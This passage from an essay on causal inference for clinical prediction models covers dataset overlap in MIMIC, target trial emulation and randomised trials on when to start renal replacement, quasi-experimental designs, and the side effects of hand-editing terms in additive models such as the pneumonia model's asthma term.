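Lengerich and colleagues treat the sodium dip's persistence across three datasets as evidence for it, and see the flatter curves for urea and age as signs of better care. Overlap between the datasets weakens both arguments. MIMIC-II covers 2001 to 2008, according to *Accessing the public MIMIC-II intensive care relational database for clinical research*. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes MIMIC-III as an update of MIMIC-II that covers 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, and *BOLD*, a dataset built from both later releases, warns that the same patients may appear in each between 2008 and 2012. The three findings of the dip therefore don't come from three separate groups of patients.

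The hospital also changed whom it admitted to intensive care. *Trends in Severity of Illness on ICU Admission and Mortality* (Fuchs, Novack and colleagues, 2014) covers its patients over 65 from 2001 to 2008. After the hospital added eight medical intensive-care beds in 2006, newly admitted intensive-care patients were less ill on average. The share who needed a ventilator fell from 56.2% to 44.8%. Death rates among intensive-care patients declined, but deaths in the hospital as a whole did not change significantly.

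With milder cases in the data, a high urea reading could indicate less serious illness than before, even if doctors' treatment of kidney problems hadn't changed. There may also have been some real improvement, since Fuchs and colleagues found slightly lower 28-day mortality after adjusting for severity. They found no clear improvement over one year among patients who survived the first 28 days.

Sample size could explain some of the smoothing in the age curve. MIMIC-IV has about three times as many stays as MIMIC-II, which reduces random noise by more than 40% and makes accidental jumps smaller. A fairer comparison would draw equally large samples from separate periods, which MIMIC-IV makes possible. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that the dataset records the approximate years of each patient's admission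 so that researchers can study changes in practice.

Lengerich and colleagues write that establishing definitive causal links between thresholds and outcomes will require prospective studies in a range of medical settings. These studies enrol patients and then follow them. Where doctors follow a threshold strictly, existing records may also support a regression discontinuity study, which compares patients just above and just below it. For creatinine, a new study would need to specify which patients with levels between 3 and 5 might benefit from earlier renal replacement, because the trials found no benefit from starting it early for patients in general.

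## Testing the hypothesis with a causal study

A causal study compares two courses of action, so the first step is to turn the curve into a claim about something people could do differently. "Risk falls above a creatinine of 5" might become "among intensive-care patients with new kidney failure, starting renal replacement at a creatinine of 4 mg/dL rather than 6 lowers the share who die within 30 days". This claim goes well beyond the curve because it assumes that renal replacement explains the fall in risk and would work as well at 4 as it seems to at higher levels. If either assumption is wrong, the study should find no benefit.

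Other curves from earlier sections can be rewritten in the same way:

| What the plot shows | A claim that a study could test |
|---|---|
| Risk jumps at age 80 | Giving patients aged 80 to 84 the same access to intensive care as patients aged 75 to 79 lowers their 30-day deaths |
| Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia | Sending asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care rather than a ward lowers their 30-day deaths |
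| Customers with larger discounts renew less often | Offering a 20% discount rather than none raises the share of customers who renew |

Nobody can assign a person an age or a history of asthma, so these claims are about a related decision instead. A discount is already a decision, but the claim about it is the opposite of what the curve suggests, because the analyst suspects that sales staff give discounts to customers who were about to leave. Each curve is also consistent with other claims. For example, if the jump at 80 comes from families asking doctors to limit treatment, a study of access to intensive care would miss that cause.

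### Writing the protocol

A randomised trial is the most direct test. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, the groups differ only by luck, even in ways that nobody recorded. If a trial would be too slow, expensive or unethical, researchers can write the protocol for the trial they would like to run and imitate it with existing records. This is called target trial emulation. For the creatinine claim, the protocol might be:

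| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults in intensive care whose creatinine reaches 4 mg/dL for the first time because of a new kidney injury, with no long-term dialysis and no emergency that requires renal replacement at once |
| Time zero | The hour when the laboratory reports that result |
| Strategies | Start renal replacement within 12 hours, or wait until creatinine reaches 6 or an emergency develops |
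| Outcome | Death from any cause within 30 days of time zero |

Excluding long-term dialysis patients removes one rival explanation for the peak in the curve. Low muscle mass and excess fluid could also explain the peak. A randomized trial would balance both factors between the groups, but a trial emulation has to adjust for them.

The choice of outcome also matters, because a treatment can affect the kidneys without affecting survival. *Immediate or delayed initiation of renal replacement therapy in patients with leptospirosis*, an emulation in patients with a bacterial infection, uses a combined outcome of death or new or worsening chronic kidney disease within a year.

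Many observational studies choose the wrong time zero. Comparing patients who started renal replacement at a creatinine of 4 with those who started at 6 leaves out everyone who waited and never started. In an invented example, 100 patients wait. Forty recover without renal replacement, though 4 of them die of something else. Ten die before their creatinine reaches 6. The other 50 start at 6, and 25 of them die. In total, 39 of the 100 patients who waited die, but the death rate among those who started at 6 is 50%. If 39% of early starters also die, timing makes no difference, yet comparing only the starters would suggest that starting early prevents 11 deaths per 100 patients.

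Something similar happened in AKIKI, a randomised trial in 31 intensive-care units. *Optimising the timing of renal replacement therapy in acute kidney injury* (Cove, MacLaren and colleagues, 2021) reports that 48.5% of the early group and 49.7% of the delayed group died within 60 days. Among the delayed patients who received renal replacement, 61.8% died. An analyst with hospital records could easily end up comparing 48.5% with 61.8%, because the records show who started treatment but not who was waiting to see whether they would need it.

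Defining treatment by what happens later in the stay causes a related error. *Observational Causal Inference in Novel Diseases* (Peysakhovich and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) studied patients admitted to a New York hospital system with COVID-19 between March and May 2020. It compared 318 patients who received a factor Xa inhibitor, a type of blood thinner, at any time in hospital with 1,963 who did not. After adjustment, the drug appeared to help about as much as steroids did. But the hospital was starting patients on the drug in the last few days before they went home, so many got it because they had recovered.

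For steroids, they counted only treatment in the first 72 hours. Regression gave treated patients 1.34 more days without organ support over three weeks, and matching gave 1.36 (95% interval −0.13 to 2.85). Later randomised trials also found that steroids help. A more aggressive dose of blood thinners showed no clear benefit, which also agreed with trials. The true result for steroids and the false one for factor Xa inhibitors were about the same size. The groups in the factor Xa comparison remained unbalanced after matching, which was a warning sign, but the explanation for the false result came from knowing how the hospital prescribed the drug.

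### Following two strategies in one set of records

At time zero, a patient who has not yet started renal replacement fits both strategies in the protocol. Analysts deal with this by cloning:

1. Copy each patient's record once for each strategy.
2. Follow each copy until the patient's actual treatment departs from its strategy, then drop it.
3. Give the remaining copies more weight, so that they stand in for similar ones that were dropped. If one in four similar patients kept to a strategy, each of those who did counts four times.

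A patient who starts treatment two days after time zero, with a creatinine of 5 and no emergency, has followed neither strategy. The analysis drops that patient's early-start copy after 12 hours and the other copy when treatment begins.

The weights correct only for recorded reasons for treatment, so the study has to assume that the records capture the reasons that matter. Peysakhovich and Aphinyanaphongs argue that this assumption is more believable when there is no settled guideline and doctors treat similar patients differently. This is the case for the creatinine question, because doctors disagree about when to treat patients without an emergency. Excluding emergencies also makes sense, because a patient with dangerously high potassium who doesn't get renal replacement is probably unusual in some way that the records may not show.

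Published trial emulations disagree about when to start renal replacement. *Timing of dialysis in acute kidney injury using routinely collected data* (Morzywołek, Steen and colleagues, 2022) compared 81 starting rules using data from 5,622 intensive-care patients in Ghent. The rules combined different thresholds for potassium and blood acidity with a criterion for low urine output. The best rule set more extreme thresholds than most trials had, including a potassium of 7 mmol/L. It lowered estimated 30-day deaths in intensive care from 12.7% to 10.5%, with about as many patients starting renal replacement as under usual care.

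In contrast, *The early bird in renal rescue* favours starting early in severe cases. Among 943 MIMIC-IV patients with the most severe stage of kidney injury, the hazard of death within 90 days was 44% lower with an early start (95% interval 8% to 66%). But patients had to stay in intensive care for more than 72 hours to be eligible, which nobody could have known at time zero. The analysis therefore excludes anyone who died sooner, including any patients whom early treatment harmed or would have saved. MIMIC-IV is also one of the databases behind the creatinine curve, so this study isn't an independent check of the curve.

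### What the randomised trials found

Cove and colleagues review five randomised trials on when to start, four of which compared an early start with a later one. The trials define severity by stages. Creatinine at twice the patient's usual level is stage 2, and more than three times that level, or 4 mg/dL, is stage 3. Low urine output can also put a patient in either stage.

| Trial | Patients | Early start | Later start | Deaths, early and later |
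|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELAIN (2016) | 231, one hospital | Within 8 hours of stage 2 | After reaching stage 3 | 39.3% and 54.7% at 90 days |
| AKIKI (2016) | 620 at stage 3, on a ventilator or blood-pressure drugs | Within 6 hours | In an emergency, at a urea nitrogen of 112 mg/dL, or after 72 hours of low urine output | 48.5% and 49.7% at 60 days |
| IDEAL-ICU (2018) | 488 with septic shock and kidney failure | Within 12 hours | After 48 hours without recovery | 58% and 54% at 90 days |
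| STARRT-AKI (2020) | 2,927 at stage 2 or 3 | Within 12 hours | In an emergency or after 72 hours | 43.9% and 43.7% at 90 days |

Only ELAIN found that an early start saved lives. It was small, and nearly half its patients had just had heart surgery. Among the 965 surgical patients in STARRT-AKI, an early start made no clear difference (odds ratio 0.96, 95% interval 0.77 to 1.21). In the three larger trials, 38% to 49% of patients in the later groups never had renal replacement. According to *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy*, survivors in the early group of STARRT-AKI were more likely to still depend on the treatment after 90 days.

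The fifth trial, AKIKI 2, tested how long doctors can wait to start dialysis. It randomised 278 patients who had already reached a urea nitrogen of 112 or gone 72 hours with little urine. Half started dialysis soon afterwards, and the others waited for an emergency or a urea nitrogen of 140. After adjustment, the hazard of death within 60 days was 65% higher with the longer wait (95% interval 9% to 150%).

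So renal replacement probably does save some patients with very poor kidney function, which could help explain why risk falls at high creatinine. But the trials give little support for using it more widely at lower creatinine levels.

However, none of the five trials assigned treatment by an absolute creatinine level alone. Someone whose usual creatinine is 0.8 reaches stage 2 at 1.6, far below the peak in the curve. The review *Treatment of Acute Kidney Injury* describes a trial in western India that came closer. Its early group started dialysis at a creatinine of 7 or a urea nitrogen of 70. A creatinine of 7 is above the peak, so this trial doesn't test the range from 3 to 5 either.

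The difference in timing between the groups was also smaller than the protocols imply. In the later group of STARRT-AKI, the median time to renal replacement was only 31 hours. The trial also excluded more than 7,000 patients because their doctors had already decided they needed urgent treatment or were about to recover. The creatinine curve includes both kinds of patients.

Cove and colleagues note a pattern that could make the hypothesis more specific. Waiting did harm in ELAIN and AKIKI 2, where 98% and nearly 80% of the patients who waited longer ended up on renal replacement anyway. Perhaps an early start helps people who will need the treatment regardless and only exposes the others to its risks. The evidence is thin because both trials were small and differed from the rest in other ways. A new trial could enrol patients with a creatinine between 3 and 5 who seem very unlikely to recover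 unaided, if doctors had a reliable way to identify them. They might do this by giving a diuretic and measuring urine output.

Such a trial might need to be large. STARRT-AKI was designed to detect a fall in deaths from 40% to 34%, which takes about 1,360 patients per group for a 90% chance of detection. Detecting a fall to 37% would take about 5,500 per group. The Bayesian reanalysis can't rule out a benefit of about 3 percentage points, so a smaller trial that found no benefit would add little.

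### Using a treatment threshold as an experiment

A strict threshold can sometimes take the place of randomisation. Suppose a hospital's rule is to start renal replacement at a creatinine of 4.0. Patients at 3.9 and 4.1 are almost equally ill, so if the death rate changes abruptly at 4.0, the treatment is the likely reason. This design is called regression discontinuity. With $X$ for creatinine, $c$ for the cutoff, $T$ for treatment (1 or 0) and $Y$ for death, the estimate is

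$$\frac{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]}{\lim_{x \downarrow c} E[T \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[T \mid X = x]}$$

The estimate is the jump in the death rate at the cutoff divided by the jump in the treated share. If the treated share goes from 20% to 60% and the death rate goes from 30% to 28%, the estimate is −2/40, or a death rate 5 percentage points lower with treatment. It applies to patients near the cutoff whose treatment depended on which side they were on. We can't use it to infer what would happen at a creatinine of 2 or 8.

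A jump in a shape function is at best a rough estimate of the numerator. In this example the step would be about −0.10 in log-odds, which most readers would overlook, even though the treatment saves one in twenty of the patients it reaches because of the rule. The program may also assign part of the step to a correlated feature such as urea, or blur it by averaging over subsamples. If the model includes a measurement that the treatment changes, such as potassium on the following day, holding it fixed removes part of the effect. Boosted trees also produce steps at values that no doctor uses as a threshold.

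So the analyst has to return to the raw data near the cutoff, fit a separate line on each side, and check several things:

- The share of patients who get the treatment jumps at the cutoff.
- Characteristics from before the test, such as age and earlier illnesses, do not jump.
- Nobody manipulates the values. If doctors repeat the test for patients at 3.9 whom they want to treat, there will be suspiciously few patients at 3.9 and too many at 4.0.
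- No other care changes at the same value. This is a concern at 4.0, where stage 3 begins and a patient may also be more likely to see a kidney specialist.

The change in treatment must also be large. Suppose the increase in renal replacement that Lengerich and colleagues found at a creatinine of 3 were a jump of 5 percentage points, with 1,000 patients close to the cutoff on each side and a quarter of them dying. Estimating the effect of treatment would mean dividing the difference in mortality by 0.05, which would multiply the standard error by 20, to about 39 percentage points, and make the study useless.

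### Instruments and changes in policy

An instrumental variable shifts treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. One candidate is the doctor on duty. Suppose some doctors start renal replacement early in 50% of eligible patients and 31% of their patients die, while other doctors start it early in 30% and 32% of their patients die. Dividing the difference in death rates by the difference in early treatment rates gives −1/20, which is again 5 percentage points fewer deaths.

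For this to be right, the patients must not differ between doctors, which is plausible if shifts are assigned in advance. It also requires that no patient would get early treatment from a cautious doctor but not from an eager one. Finally, the doctors' habits must affect survival only through the timing of renal replacement, which is the hardest condition to defend. A doctor who starts it early may also give less fluid or order more tests, and researchers can't use hospital records to rule out that these differences affect survival.

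If a hospital changes its rules, a difference-in-differences study can compare it with one that doesn't. Suppose hospital A lowers its threshold from 6 to 4, and deaths among eligible patients fall from 40% to 34%. At hospital B, which keeps its old rule, they fall from 38% to 36% over the same years. The estimated effect is

$$(34 - 40) - (36 - 38) = -4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The comparison removes lasting differences between the hospitals and any improvement that both shared. It assumes that deaths would have fallen equally at both without the new rule. Similar trends in earlier years make this more plausible, but they can't rule out another change at the same time. If the hospital behind MIMIC had changed its creatinine threshold in 2006, when it added intensive-care beds and began admitting milder cases, the estimated effect of the threshold would have included the effect of those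 other changes.

### Why the test needs other data

An analyst who searches many curves for surprising shapes will find some by chance. Suppose there are 20 places where a curve might drop, and none of the drops is real. The largest apparent drop will be about 1.9 standard errors on average. Testing it on the same records will make it look convincing again, because they contain the same chance variation that produced it. In a new sample, the average drop at that place is zero. Real effects also tend to look larger than they are in the data where they were first noticed.

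Choosing the best of 81 treatment rules carries the same risk of making the chosen rule look better than it is. Morzywołek and colleagues therefore repeatedly chose a rule on part of their data and evaluated it on the rest. This gave a death rate of 10.7% instead of 10.5%, so the effect of selection was small. They still call the result a hypothesis and recommend a trial in several hospitals, since any confounding in the Ghent data would affect both parts.

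Researchers also split their data when they used an additive model to identify COVID-19 patients who might benefit from steroids. They had records of 3,108 hospital patients, 193 of whom received steroids within a day of admission. They trained the model on half of the patients and looked at its curve for the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell. This ratio is a marker of inflammation. They used the curve to choose three ranges of the ratio, then estimated the effect of steroids in the other half of the patients. They found no clear benefit on average, with a risk ratio of 0.96 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.09), but did find one for patients whose neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio was between 6 and 25.

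Randomised trials had already shown that steroids help patients with severe COVID-19, but that doesn't confirm this way of choosing whom to treat. The half used for testing had only about 100 treated patients, spread over three ranges. Steroid use also rose during the months when death rates fell for other reasons, and splitting the patients at random leaves that confounding in both halves. A proper test would randomise patients within each range and compare the effects.

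Records from a different hospital are better than a random split, because coding habits and admission rules will differ as well as the patients. The analyst should fix the cutoff, the outcome and the method before looking at the new data. Later releases of the same database may not count as new data, because they can overlap with earlier ones, as versions of MIMIC do.

### Smoking and sudden infant death

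*Maternal smoking before and during pregnancy* (2019) bases a causal claim on a dose-response curve of the kind an additive model produces. The study covered about 20 million US births from 2007 to 2011 and 19,127 sudden unexpected infant deaths, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2019). The odds of death rose with each additional daily cigarette from 1 to 20, then levelled off. The reported increase of 0.07 per cigarette must be in the odds ratio rather than the odds, because only about one baby in 1,000 died this way.

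The study concludes that smoking in pregnancy accounts for 22% of these deaths "if we assume causality". The Academy's press release puts this at about 800 preventable deaths a year and leaves out the assumption.

*Maternal smoking behaviour during pregnancy* (Hudson and Muraca, 2026) provides a check on separate data, covering 16.5 million US births from 2017 to 2021. Compared with babies whose mothers didn't smoke, babies of women who smoked heavily throughout pregnancy had 2.81 times the odds of sudden unexpected death (95% interval 2.67 to 2.94). For light smokers the ratio was 2.47 (2.19 to 2.78). The association therefore appeared in these data too, but the rise with dose was much less clear. This was a weak test of the curve's shape, because it only compared women above and below 20 cigarettes a day. Among women who smoked throughout pregnancy, the data also have nine times as many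 heavy smokers as light smokers, which seems too many for a cutoff of a pack a day and may indicate a coding problem.

If we apply the adjusted odds ratios to the newer counts and again assume causality, smoking during pregnancy would account for about 15% of the deaths instead of 22%. Even if the effect of smoking is constant, the share of deaths it causes depends on how many women smoke.

Confounding remains a concern. Adjustment for recorded factors cut the odds ratio for heavy smokers from 5.58 to 2.81, and the data have no information on alcohol. The Hospitalist reports that the 2019 study's researchers also acknowledged possible confounding by alcohol and social circumstances. Babies of women who smoked before pregnancy but not during it still had 1.6 to 1.8 times the odds of death. If the women reported their smoking accurately, smoking during pregnancy can't explain this. Some of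 the women may have started again after the birth, or they may differ from non-smokers in ways the study didn't record.

Heavy smokers who continued smoking during pregnancy had an odds ratio of about 1.75 compared with those who stopped beforehand. This comparison lowers the E-value from 5.1 to 2.9. Only a fairly strong confounder could still explain the whole association, so smoking in pregnancy probably causes some of these deaths, but the exact share is uncertain.

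A randomised trial could hardly settle the question. Assigning women to smoke would be unethical, so a trial would have to offer smokers help with quitting. If quitting lowers the risk by 23%, as the 2019 figures suggest, the trial would need about 70,000 smokers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even if everyone in one group quit and nobody in the other did. If the offer raised the share who quit by only 10 percentage points, the trial would need nearly 8 million per group.

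A difference-in-differences study of cigarette taxes would be more practical. It would compare the change in infant deaths in states that raised the tax with the change in states that didn't. A higher tax also reduces smoking after the birth and by other people in the home. The study would estimate the effect of the tax on infant deaths, which is what a legislator needs to know, but it wouldn't show how much of that effect came from reduced smoking during pregnancy.

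## Deciding whether to use or edit the model

A causal study can take years, and someone has to decide whether to use the model before it is finished. That decision depends on what the model is for. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write that a model that only estimates risk may not need causal inference, but one that influences treatment does.

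### Forecasting and choosing who gets care

Caruana makes the same distinction about the pneumonia model. In his slides, the original model is correct for actuarial use, such as the insurer's forecast discussed earlier, but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

A non-causal curve does no harm if the prediction won't lead anybody to treat a patient differently in a way that could change the outcome. In that case, the usual checks on new patients show whether the forecasts are still good. Those checks need repeating because, as *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* (2026) points out, new treatment strategies can change how the features relate to the outcome. If hospitals stopped giving asthmatics extra care, for example, the insurer's forecast would be wrong too.

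Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond to a claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile at best and harmful at worst. They call it overstated because such models aim to predict a person's probability of an outcome, not the effect of changing a risk factor. This is a good defence of using a model to forecast outcomes, but a weaker defence of using one to decide who gets a hospital bed.

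### Six repairs and their side effects

If the model will guide care, there are several ways to change a suspicious term, and an invented example shows how they differ. Of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 200 have asthma. The death rate is 8% among asthmatics and 12% among the others. The data also record that 160 of the asthmatics and 40 of the others carry an inhaler. Among patients with the same asthma status, the death rate is the same with or without an inhaler, so the model has a negative asthma term and a flat inhaler term.

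Suppose we also know that 20% of the asthmatics would die if they got the same care as everyone else. The model's users want to know the risk under that ordinary care. The last column gives each version's AUC on new patients from the same hospitals.

| Version of the model | Risk for asthmatics with / without inhaler | Risk for others with / without inhaler | Predicted deaths (112 recorded) | AUC |
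|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% / 8% | 12% / 12% | 112 | 0.532 |
| Asthma term set to zero | 11.1% / 11.1% | 11.1% / 11.1% | 111 | 0.500 |
| Asthma term redrawn to the known risk | 20% / 20% | 12% / 12% | 136 | 0.468 |
| Asthma dropped, model refitted | 8.8% / 11.8% | 8.8% / 11.8% | 112 | 0.524 |
| Asthmatics removed, model refitted | 12% / 12% | 12% / 12% | 120 | 0.500 |
| Asthmatics relabelled as deaths, model refitted | about 100% | 12% / 12% | about 296 | 0.468 |

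*Setting the term to zero* doesn't change any other term, so the inhaler term stays flat. Caruana and colleagues note that removing a centred term doesn't bias the predictions overall, and the total here barely changes. But the edit also lowers the predicted risk of the 800 other patients from 12%, which was correct, to 11.1%. An editor can avoid this by giving asthmatics the same score as the other patients instead of setting both scores to zero.

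The result of an edit also depends on how the program divided the credit between features. Because the pneumonia model includes a count of diseases, versions of it can have different asthma terms but make identical predictions. Those predictions will differ once someone sets the asthma term to zero. Likewise, if an EBM had given part of the credit for asthma to inhaler use, that part would remain after the edit.

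*Redrawing the term* also leaves the other terms alone, and it is the only repair in the table that gives the right answer for ordinary care. The predicted number of deaths rises above the recorded number because the model now predicts deaths under ordinary care, which the asthmatics didn't get. If the editor centres the redrawn term again, they should also adjust the intercept, or everyone else's predicted risk will fall. Finding the 20% is the hard part in practice.

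*Forcing the term to be monotone* means allowing it only to rise, or only to fall. Caruana recommends doing this after training, using the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which merges neighbouring values whose scores are in the wrong order and gives them their average score, weighted by the number of cases. For a yes-or-no feature like asthma, this is the same as setting the term to zero. The average score and the other terms stay the same. If the program imposes the constraint during training instead, correlated features can absorb the effect that the constraint keeps out of this term.

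Making a curve monotone can remove its odd shape but leave it badly wrong. In the earlier blood test example, the observed risks at levels 2 to 5 were 10%, 20%, 16.5% and 22%, with the drop at level 4 occurring because doctors treated most patients from that level upwards. If levels 3 and 4 had equal numbers of patients, the algorithm would merge them at about 18%. The risk without treatment was 20% at level 3 and 30% at level 4, so the edit makes the estimate for level 3 worse and hardly improves the estimate for level 4.

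*Dropping the feature and refitting* lets the model use inhalers as a proxy for asthma. Of the 200 patients with inhalers, 160 have asthma, so their death rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 12% = 8.8%. The refitted model learns this rate and fits the recorded total exactly. If a hospital sends home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 10%, it sends home all 200 asthmatics under the original model, 160 of them and 40 other patients under the refitted model, and nobody under the zeroed model. Caruana therefore advises keeping potentially offending features in the model during training and editing their terms afterwards.

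*Removing the asthmatics and refitting* keeps inhaler use from standing in for asthma, because the remaining data contain no asthmatics. The model then gives an asthmatic the same prediction as any other patient with the same remaining features. It has less data, though, and its estimate for inhaler use comes from only 40 people. It will also overpredict deaths among asthmatics as long as they keep getting extra care, and an evaluation that leaves out asthmatics would not detect this.

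*Relabelling* means changing the recorded outcomes. Caruana and colleagues mention setting the outcome to 1 for every asthmatic, to reflect the care they received, and concede that this confounds care with death. The predictions are then no longer probabilities of dying. The model can also attribute the false deaths to features correlated with asthma. If someone later dropped the asthma column and refitted the model, it would predict an 82% risk for anyone with an inhaler. Recording a combined outcome of death or intensive care would be more honest, but this requires knowing who received intensive care.

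### Why held-out data can penalise a correct repair

The redrawn model in the table gives the correct risks under ordinary care, yet its AUC is worse than guessing. Patients in the test set got the same care as those in the training set, so few of the asthmatics died, and a model that ranks them as high-risk gets a low AUC. A model refitted without asthma scores almost as well as the original because it preserves most of the pattern that the editor wanted to remove. Someone who chose between the two repairs by test accuracy would therefore choose the refitted model, which is the wrong one.

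Test accuracy is still informative for some edits. If the drop in risk above age 100 is due to overfitting, flattening it shouldn't reduce accuracy on a large enough set of new patients. If a dip in risk comes from effective treatment, removing it should reduce accuracy wherever doctors still give that treatment. So it helps to write down the reason for an edit before checking accuracy, because a fall in accuracy would be evidence against overfitting but consistent with a treatment effect.

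### What happened when clinicians edited models

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models by hand. A user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it monotone or set it to zero. The program shows how each edit affects accuracy, overall and for the patients concerned, and logs the edit so the user can undo it.

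The team used it on the pneumonia model. They set the asthma term to zero and gave patients over 100 the same score as slightly younger ones. The age edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and changed two correct classifications into false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. An edit can therefore matter a great deal to the people it affects while barely changing overall accuracy. These patients were also in the training data, so the check is weak evidence about whether the original drop in score above age 100 was overfitting.

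A second model, built from the records of 26,564 children at a large hospital, predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, with an AUC of 0.865. A physician on the team flattened a dip in the risk curve between 103 and 104°F because it might make doctors think these children were healthier than they were. The suggested cause of the dip was that doctors wait to see whether medicine brings the fever down, which delays treatment beyond the period the model covers. This is plausible but untested. The physician also raised the scores for very low blood pressure, even though many of the readings were probably errors. That edit needs no causal explanation because it rests on the judgment that missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm.

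Wang and colleagues also watched seven data scientists edit a model of loan repayment. The predicted chance of repayment rose as applicants' debt went from 0% to 3% of income. Five participants thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the score for low debt anyway, one of them because they thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. Another participant worried that with such a tool, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

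Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) describe a more systematic inspection in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They trained an EBM on 15,589 intensive-care stays at the University Hospital Münster to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The model had 80 single-feature curves and 5 heat maps. Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on possible problems to look for, then went through all 85 plots in four hours. They found problems with 33 and removed 18.

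The team had the strongest grounds for removing five curves for partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how fast blood clots. Histograms showed that the hospital had changed its measuring procedure in 2019, so the old curves would not apply to new patients. The team removed ten functions, including all five heat maps, at least partly because it couldn't interpret them, and six at least partly because they contradicted medical knowledge.

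| Münster model | Precision-recall score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| 80 curves and 5 heat maps | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| 67 curves left after inspection | 0.119 | 0.680 |

The precision-recall score measures how well the model finds rare cases without raising too many false alarms. Hegselmann and colleagues report that inspection improved performance, but it did so only relative to the model with heat maps. The model with 80 curves and no heat maps did slightly better than the final one. All differences in the precision-recall score are smaller than the reported standard deviations of about 0.02. The inspection therefore did little harm to accuracy, but there is no good evidence that removing the 13 single-feature curves improved the predictions.

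More worrying, the team reported that most functions had at least one partial problem and that it was hard to decide which were bad enough to remove. Members also said they tended to construct explanations without clear evidence, and to trust that the algorithm had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have removed different functions.

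### The objection that an edit is a causal claim too

An editor who raises the asthma term is making a causal claim, that asthma is dangerous under the care chosen using the model. Someone who reads the unedited curve as showing that asthma is protective is also making a causal claim. A doctor's intuition isn't enough to establish either claim.

In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) show that a model can work well even when a feature's effect runs in a surprising direction, which is a reason to be wary of editing anything that looks wrong. They simulated 20,000 hospital patients and trained a model to diagnose kidney disease. The model was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.80, but it predicted lower risk for older patients. In the simulation, age actually raises the risk, but age and kidney disease both lead to hospital admission, which makes admission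 a collider. The negative relationship is therefore real among people already in hospital, and a doctor who "corrected" it would make the diagnoses worse.

Leaving a term in the model is also a choice. If a hospital uses the pneumonia model unedited to decide whom to send home, it acts as though asthmatics will stay safe with less care. The evidence for that assumption is at least as weak as the evidence for setting the term to zero.

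This reply is strongest when one mistake is much worse than the other. Sending home an asthmatic who needed intensive care could be fatal, while keeping one who could have gone home usually just takes up a bed. But the cautious edit can also harm patients. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for patients with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home. If asthmatics did well only because hospitals admitted mild cases, raising their scores would expose some of them to that danger without benefit.

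A hospital can also leave decisions about asthmatics to doctors instead of using the model, so no one has to guess the correct term. If a large share of the curves are doubtful, this becomes impractical, and the model probably shouldn't guide treatment at all.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

A better approach is to build a model for the question that doctors are asking, such as "what is this patient's risk if we treat, and what is it if we don't?" With $A$ for the treatment and $X$ for the patient's features, the model should estimate

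$$E[Y \mid do(A = a), X = x]$$

for each treatment $a$ under consideration. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, develop such models for heart attacks and strokes, using the records of 4 million people in the UK.

In one example, Jane is 65 and has type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model predicts a ten-year risk of 17.68% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% if she doesn't. The difference probably arises because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk, in ways that the other features don't fully capture. Reading it causally would imply that the drugs harm her.

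The simplest correction is to fix the drug's coefficient at a value from randomised trials and then fit the rest of the model. Jane's risk is then 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without. This resembles redrawing a term, except that the new value comes from trials and the other terms adjust to it. The correction requires that the trial estimate apply to the model's population and hold the same features fixed, and that there be no unmeasured confounding.

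The corrected model can still underestimate Jane's risk at her next appointment. Suppose the drugs lower her blood pressure to 120 within three months. If her doctor enters the new reading, her predicted risk on the drugs falls again, to 11.05%. Blood pressure is a mediator of the drugs' effect, so the model counts the benefit of lowering it twice, once in the drug coefficient and once in the lower reading. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by keeping her pre-treatment blood pressure in the model, which gives 13.01% with the drugs and 17.54% without them at both visits.

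Another model covers diet, exercise and statins through their effects on blood pressure, weight and cholesterol. Fixing all three effects at causal values worsened calibration, raising the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.1 to about 0.5 percentage points. A two-part model brought the gap back to 0.1. It uses an ordinary predictive model for the patient's starting risk and a causal model only for the effects of changes.

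These calibration figures don't show that the treatment effects are right. Nobody can observe Jane both on and off the drugs, so the team constructed the missing outcomes using the same effects they had built into the models. They recommend repeating the check with effects 10% or 20% larger or smaller.

The 14,199 pneumonia records alone are not enough to build such a model, because they include no outpatients and do not record treatments. An estimate of the effect of hospital care would have to come from another source, but a trial that sent high-risk patients home would be hard to justify.

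Risk under one treatment may also be the wrong basis for a decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes ordinary risk models, models of risk under each treatment, and rules that choose patients by how much treatment would help them. When treatment is limited, the best rule is to treat the people expected to benefit most. They may not be the people at highest risk, since some patients will die with or without treatment.

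### Accurate models that do harm

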